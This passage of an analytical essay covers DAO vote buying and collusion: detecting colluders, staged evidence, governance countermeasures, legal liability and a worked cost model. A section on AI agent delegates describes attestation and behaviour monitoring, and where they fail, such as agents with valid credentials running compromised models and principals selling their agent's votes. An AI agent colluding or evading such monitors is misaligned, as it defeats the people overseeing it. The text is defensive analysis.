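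share of flagged agents that are guilty = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Reducing the false alarm rate to 1% would raise this share to about 65% if the detector still caught 90% of colluders. But reducing false alarms usually means setting a stricter threshold, which also misses more colluders.

The problem is much worse when a monitor tests pairs of agents. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs. If the 20 colluders work in 10 pairs, a detector with the same error rates would flag nine guilty pairs and almost 25,000 innocent ones. A monitor should therefore start with pairs it already has reason to suspect.

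A second test can help if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. With the same error rates, it would flag about 16 of the 18 colluders but only two or three of the 49 honest agents, so about 87% of the agents flagged by both tests would be colluders. Two tests based on voting records would not improve accuracy this much, because both would tend to flag honest agents who agree with each other. Combining voting records with evidence of payments would probably work better.

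### Staged evidence and accusations without proof

Someone may deliberately create misleading evidence through a false-flag operation, staging a crime so that others will blame an opponent. The expected loser of a vote, for example, could run a cartel for the other side and then expose it. If he used a Dark DAO, the advertisements and payments would be real. Attestation could show which program made the payments, but not who funded it or why.

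Someone who wants to fake evidence of vote buying might not need to bribe anyone. A Dark DAO can prove that it controls at least 10% of the tokens, so a whale who owns that many could move them into encumbered wallets and produce the proof for little more than the transaction fees. He could also contact the Dark DAO's contract from hundreds of new accounts to make it look popular, or send small payments to his opponents' supporters after the vote to make them look bribed. Investigators who rely on ledger metadata and money flows therefore need to consider who would benefit if they believed the evidence.

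An accuser may also discredit a vote without any proof, since the existence of a Dark DAO can be enough to cast doubt on the result. The winners cannot prove that the Dark DAO bought no votes, and the accuser can attribute the lack of evidence to its secrecy. Asking every voter to prove complete knowledge of her key afterwards wouldn't rule out vote buying, since an enclave might have released the key once voting closed.

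The DAO can at least check whether the accusation would matter if it were true. Suppose a proposal passes by 65% to 35%, and the accuser claims that a briber bought 10% of the votes cast. Even if every seller would otherwise have voted no, the proposal would have passed by 55% to 45%. Each vote bought from an opponent changes the margin by two votes, so the briber would have needed more than 15% of the votes to change the result. If the proposal had passed by 52% to 48%, a claim that he bought 3% would put the result in doubt, and the winners might have no way to disprove the claim.

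## Choosing countermeasures

A DAO can limit the effect of vote buying even if it can't detect the purchases or identify the buyer. It can reduce what a buyer gains by winning a vote, give people time to refuse the result, or make each vote more expensive to buy.

### Limits, advice and vetoes

In *Governance*, an essay on alternatives to token voting, Buterin recommends limiting what a vote can decide. Token holders at Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, can fund new versions of the software, but users choose whether to switch to them, so a briber who wins such a vote gains little. The drawback is that the DAO may lack the power to deal with an emergency. Buterin concedes that limits work poorly for grants, because an attacker can request the money for himself.

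A cap on each grant limits the loss but may not make bribery unprofitable. If voters want compensation for the value their tokens lose, cutting the grant by 90% also cuts the price of their votes by 90%. The cap deters a briber only when the capped grant is close to his fixed costs, such as the cost of finding voters who will sell.

The Hacking Distributed post recommends using votes for "signals not decisions". A person or committee then makes the decision and can ignore a suspicious result. This prevents a bought majority from emptying the treasury automatically, but it concentrates power that the DAO was meant to spread out. The safeguard fails if the decision-makers always follow the vote, or if the briber pays them instead of the voters.

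A delay with a veto leaves more power with the voters. Arbitrum waits eight days before making technical changes, and its 12-member Security Council can veto them during that time. In *DAO Discussion*, a forum thread about votes a buyer had rented through LobbyFi, the Arbitrum Foundation suggested a similar pause for payments. A trusted group would hold the money and return it if the DAO disqualified the votes. Disqualifying votes requires evidence of vote buying, whereas a veto can be based on the proposal's merits.

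The group with the veto becomes a target. blockful's *Governance Security* describes how a security company openly bought votes for itself in a Security Council election to demonstrate the danger. Delegates noticed and outvoted it, but they might not have reacted if the purchase had been secret. blockful estimated that a guaranteed seat would cost about 30 million ARB, then worth $8.5 million. Emergency upgrades need approval from nine of the 12 members, so four corrupt members could block them.

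Such a council has great power even when it is honest. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* reports that Arbitrum's council upgraded a core contract in April 2026 after about $71 million in stolen funds reached the network. A DAO that only wants protection from bad grants can let its council cancel payments but not redirect them.

### Leaving, forking and revoking

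A right to leave protects people who lose a vote. Lido stakes Ether for its users, who hold a token called stETH that represents their deposits. Holders of a different token, LDO, govern the service. According to Lido's *Dual Governance 101*, an approved proposal waits four days before it takes effect. If users lock up 1% of all stETH in protest, the wait grows by five days, and it can reach 45 days as more users join. If they lock up 10%, all proposals stop until the protesters have withdrawn their deposits, according to Lido's *Dual Governance*.

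Bribing LDO holders therefore doesn't give an attacker immediate control over users' money. But withdrawals can take weeks or months, and good proposals have to wait too. A large stETH holder could also threaten to freeze the system unless the DAO paid him. *LDO+stETH dual governance (continuation)* adds that most users can't judge a proposal's risks themselves, so they depend on warnings that many may not hear in time to leave.

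Users can also fork a project, which means copying its software and records and continuing without the attacker. Buterin points out that this works much better for a blockchain than for an application that holds outside assets. Users could copy the lending service MakerDAO, but the copy wouldn't contain the Ether locked in the original. Forking also can't recover dollars or Ether stolen from a treasury.

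People can sometimes revoke a credential in person. If a seller can secretly cancel a ballot that her encumbered key has already cast, the buyer can't be sure of getting what he paid for. To offer in-person revocation, the organizers need offices and a way to recognize each voter, which would be difficult for a DAO with anonymous members around the world. A buyer could also discourage revocation by demanding a deposit that the seller loses if she revokes. The Hacking Distributed post suggests that a business like a bail bondsman could guarantee sellers who can't afford a deposit, and use legal or physical threats to keep them from revoking.

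### Making voters pay for bad decisions

Pivotal bribes are cheap because each seller expects the result to be the same without her vote. Buterin proposes making voters personally responsible for what they support. After a serious attack, for example, users could create a fork that destroys the coins used to vote for the attack. A seller with $50 in tokens who saw a 10% chance of this would want about $5 in compensation, even if her vote made no difference.

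A fork that takes away vote sellers' coins would need public ballots to identify those coins. The DAO would also have to stop sellers from moving their tokens between the vote and the fork. Honest voters who made a mistake would lose their coins too, and may decide that not voting is safer.

For ordinary decisions, *Votes as buy orders* presents a milder version as a response to vote buying that may be hidden. Anyone who votes for a proposal must offer to buy more tokens at slightly below the current price. Suppose a token costs $1 and a yes vote requires an offer to buy 100 more at 95 cents. If the proposal passes and the price falls to 50 cents, the voter pays $95 for tokens worth $50 and loses $45. In the earlier example of a pivotal bribe, the briber won with 52 sellers for 52 cents. He would now also have to cover the sellers' losses, which total $2,340.

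This method favours people with spare cash, and it works only if the token's price reflects the harm. A corrupt grant of $50,000 may hardly affect the price of a large DAO's token. In CoinDesk's *The 'Dark DAO' Threat*, Arthur Breitman, a co-founder of the blockchain Tezos, called large enough personal stakes the only viable protection. Daian warned in the same article that remedies could be so complex that they create new vulnerabilities.

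### Controls on AI agents

The same limits and delays can apply when AI agents vote or trade. Four further measures apply to the agents and their principals:

| Measure | What it blocks | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published program, attested when it runs | Secret replacement of the program | Review of every update | Someone forges the attestation, or the model misbehaves |
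| Registered identity | One principal posing as many | Privacy, and a registry to run | People rent out their identities |
| Principal's control of keys and funds | Deals the agent makes without permission | Slower action | The principal wants to collude |
| Principal's legal liability | The excuse that the agent acted alone | Fewer people willing to use agents | The principal is anonymous, abroad or has no money |

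*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares registered identities to car licence plates. The registry can keep a principal's name confidential and reveal it only for legal action. The paper points out that agent IDs are useful only if other parties recognize them, while tools for human approval or for undoing an agent's actions help even if few others adopt them. A DAO with little money should probably start with those tools.

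Identity checks and attestation establish different things. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) warns that an agent can present valid credentials while running a compromised model. Attestation also needs to cover everything that affects the agent's behaviour. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) describes Omega, a system that measures the agent, its base model, any add-ons that adjust the model, and its tools. Other agents can check these measurements before they agree to work with the measured agent.

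These controls are better at restraining a disloyal agent than a dishonest principal. Reid and colleagues explicitly exclude cases where a human principal breaks the agreed rules. A member selling her AI delegate's vote is one such case.

### The problem of proving a negative

A single valid attestation shows that an approved program is running, but showing that nobody has made a side agreement about the agent's vote would require checking every other enclave in the world and every private promise made without one.

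Suppose Dana's attested agent votes for grants that match her stated preferences. A program in a briber's enclave will pay Dana $500 if the briber's grant passes, so she tells her agent to favour projects like his. The agent follows its published program exactly and its attestation is accurate, but the agent has no information about the $500.

An agent can prove some negatives about things that exist only inside its enclave. If its program created the voting key and can never release it, the attestation and source code show that no other program has a copy. The program can also show that it won't pay a bribe from an account that only it controls. But it can't show that Dana has no other account, or that nobody has promised to pay her brother.

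*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) extends attestation from an agent's code to its behaviour. Its system, AEGIS, checks whether an agent's observed actions fit its authorized job and looks for patterns among agents on the same computing cluster. This could expose an agent that contacts a rival without permission, but not Dana's deal, because she is allowed to change her preferences.

### Enclaves as overseers

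A DAO could admit only agents whose attested programs cannot make side agreements. For example, an approved program might read the public proposals and the member's preferences, produce a ballot with reasons, and have no other inputs or outputs. It would create its own voting key, so the member couldn't put it under a briber's control. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes a related safeguard, in which the hardware signs each action so nobody can later deny which program took it.

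An enclave can also preserve evidence. An agent's program could encrypt a record of every negotiation for an independent panel, which would open it only after a complaint. The panel would then have a transcript that an NDAI agreement would delete. However, the stored secrets would be worth stealing, and colluding principals could still arrange their deal elsewhere.

Whoever approves the programs gains considerable power and could exclude a competitor's agent, delay a security fix, or approve a model that tends to favour certain applicants. A briber might then find it cheaper to corrupt one approver than dozens of members.

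The DAO can limit this power by publishing the source code and test results, requiring two independent reviewers to agree, and giving rejected developers reasons and a chance to appeal. Members should also be able to take part without an approved agent. These safeguards take time and money, so a small DAO may do better with a simple program that many people can inspect.

### What the law covers

US federal law makes it a crime to pay, offer to pay or accept payment for voting in an election that includes candidates for federal office. Because an offer alone can be a crime, prosecutors may not need to know what happened inside an enclave if they can show who advertised the bribe.

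Competitors who agree to fix prices break the Sherman Act in the United States and Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty in Europe, including when they agree through software. Even if an enclave deletes the record of the negotiations, the companies had to choose the program and give it their bidding keys. If investigators find the program, its minimum bid may be clearer evidence than an ambiguous email. A cartel member who confesses could show them the program and its attested digest.

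Laws on public elections generally don't cover a vote among token holders. Other laws might, depending on the country and the DAO's legal form. For example, an applicant who lies to win a grant may commit fraud, and a delegate who secretly takes money may breach a duty to the people she represents. A DAO needs local legal advice before it relies on these laws.

A DAO can reduce the uncertainty with a contract. According to the Arbitrum thread, candidates for the committee had to pass an identity check and sign an agreement with a legal entity that covered conflicts of interest and self-dealing. A grant contract could similarly require the applicant to declare that it hasn't paid for votes, and to return the money if the declaration is false. One group of delegates, also writing in *DAO Discussion*, proposed adding rules on vote buying to Arbitrum's code of conduct. Such rules bind only people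 whom the DAO can identify and penalize.

AI agents are not legal entities, as Chan and colleagues note, so liability has to fall on a person or company. If the law requires proof that the principal knew about a deal, an enclave that hides the negotiation makes it easier for the principal to claim ignorance. Holding principals liable whether or not they knew removes that defense, but it also punishes an honest principal whose agent was hacked.

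Liability also has to be large enough to make the expected gain from collusion negative. If collusion earns $40,000 and the chance of being caught is 10%, the penalty must exceed $400,000. A $5,000 deposit would reduce the expected gain by only $500.

### The case against broad restriction

A ban on enclaves or encumbered keys would also block their use for privacy and honest cooperation. It would be hard to enforce against a briber who already hides what he does, so it would mostly burden lawful users.

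Several delegates in the Arbitrum thread similarly argued that banning vote buying itself would drive it into private deals, whereas LobbyFi publishes its sales and gives opponents a chance to respond. blockful's defeat supports this view. But openness has limits. The election that started the debate used secret ballots, and the candidate who was supposed to benefit said he couldn't verify that the purchased votes had gone to him.

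Open sales can also be unfair. One delegate pointed out that LobbyFi customers can gain votes after voting starts, which ordinary members can't do. The Foundation argued that staying silent would encourage the practice. A reasonable compromise is to require disclosure of all vote purchases and prohibit applicants from buying votes on their own grants, since these rules target the harmful conduct and leave the technology available for other uses.

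### A worked assessment

A hypothetical DAO awards $600,000 in grants each quarter, and its 400 members hold equal numbers of tokens. Every member has an AI delegate that votes according to her preferences, and she can change its vote until voting closes. One applicant asks for the whole $600,000 for a worthless project. Without bribes, 160 delegates would vote yes and 240 would vote no.

The briber needs to convert 41 votes to win by 201 to 199. If members already use encumbered wallets and accept $20 each, the votes cost $820. If the theft reduces the value of the tokens by $600,000, each member loses $1,500, and fully compensating 41 members costs $61,500. Either way, the bribes cost much less than the grant, so the DAO shouldn't rely on the price of votes for protection.

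It chooses these measures:

- **A cap.** No applicant can receive more than $100,000 per quarter, and each must register the people who own it. Large honest projects will have to apply repeatedly.
- **Fixed preferences.** Members set their delegates' preferences before they see the proposals. After that, a member can only withdraw her delegate's vote. Grants need yes votes from 201 of the 400 delegates, so buying withdrawals can't help a bad grant pass. The cost is that delegates can't take account of a member's later change of mind.
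- **Attested delegates.** Each voting key exists only inside a published program that two independent reviewers have approved. The machines run in data centres that the members don't control.
- **A delay and veto.** Payments wait 14 days. A panel of seven people can cancel a grant by majority vote, but can't send the money elsewhere.
- **A deposit and contract.** Applicants deposit $10,000, which they lose if the panel finds that they cheated. They also sign a declaration that they haven't paid for votes.

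The DAO doesn't ask for proofs of complete knowledge, because it wants its delegates' keys to be restricted. It publishes every ballot after voting closes, since members gain little from hiding how their software voted and investigators may need the record. A fork wouldn't recover stolen grants, and in-person revocation would cost too much for members in many countries.

To test the plan, suppose the briber still finds a way to control 41 delegates for $820, perhaps by paying members to set suitable preferences in advance. He also spends $15,000 on recruiting them and writing a convincing application. If the panel stops a share q of such grants and keeps the deposit each time, his expected profit is

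(1 − q) × $100,000 − q × $10,000 − $15,820

| Share of corrupt grants stopped | Briber's expected profit |
|---|---|
| 50% | $29,180 |
| 70% | $7,180 |
| 80% | −$3,820 |
| 90% | −$14,820 |

The panel has to stop about 77% of corrupt grants to make bribery unprofitable. If the briber uses the same sellers for six applications, each through a different front company, he can spread the $15,000 over all of them, and the panel would have to stop about 88%. The DAO should therefore spend more on checking applicants and projects than on making its enclaves slightly more secure.

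The most likely remaining attack is a plausible but dishonest project, backed by members who sold their preferences before the proposal appeared. The briber could also mislead the delegates with false forum posts, or bribe four members of the panel. A grant to one such project would cost the DAO up to $100,000, and six front companies could take the full quarterly budget of $600,000. If the DAO can't afford to lose that much, it should reduce the budget until the panel has shown it can catch bad applications.
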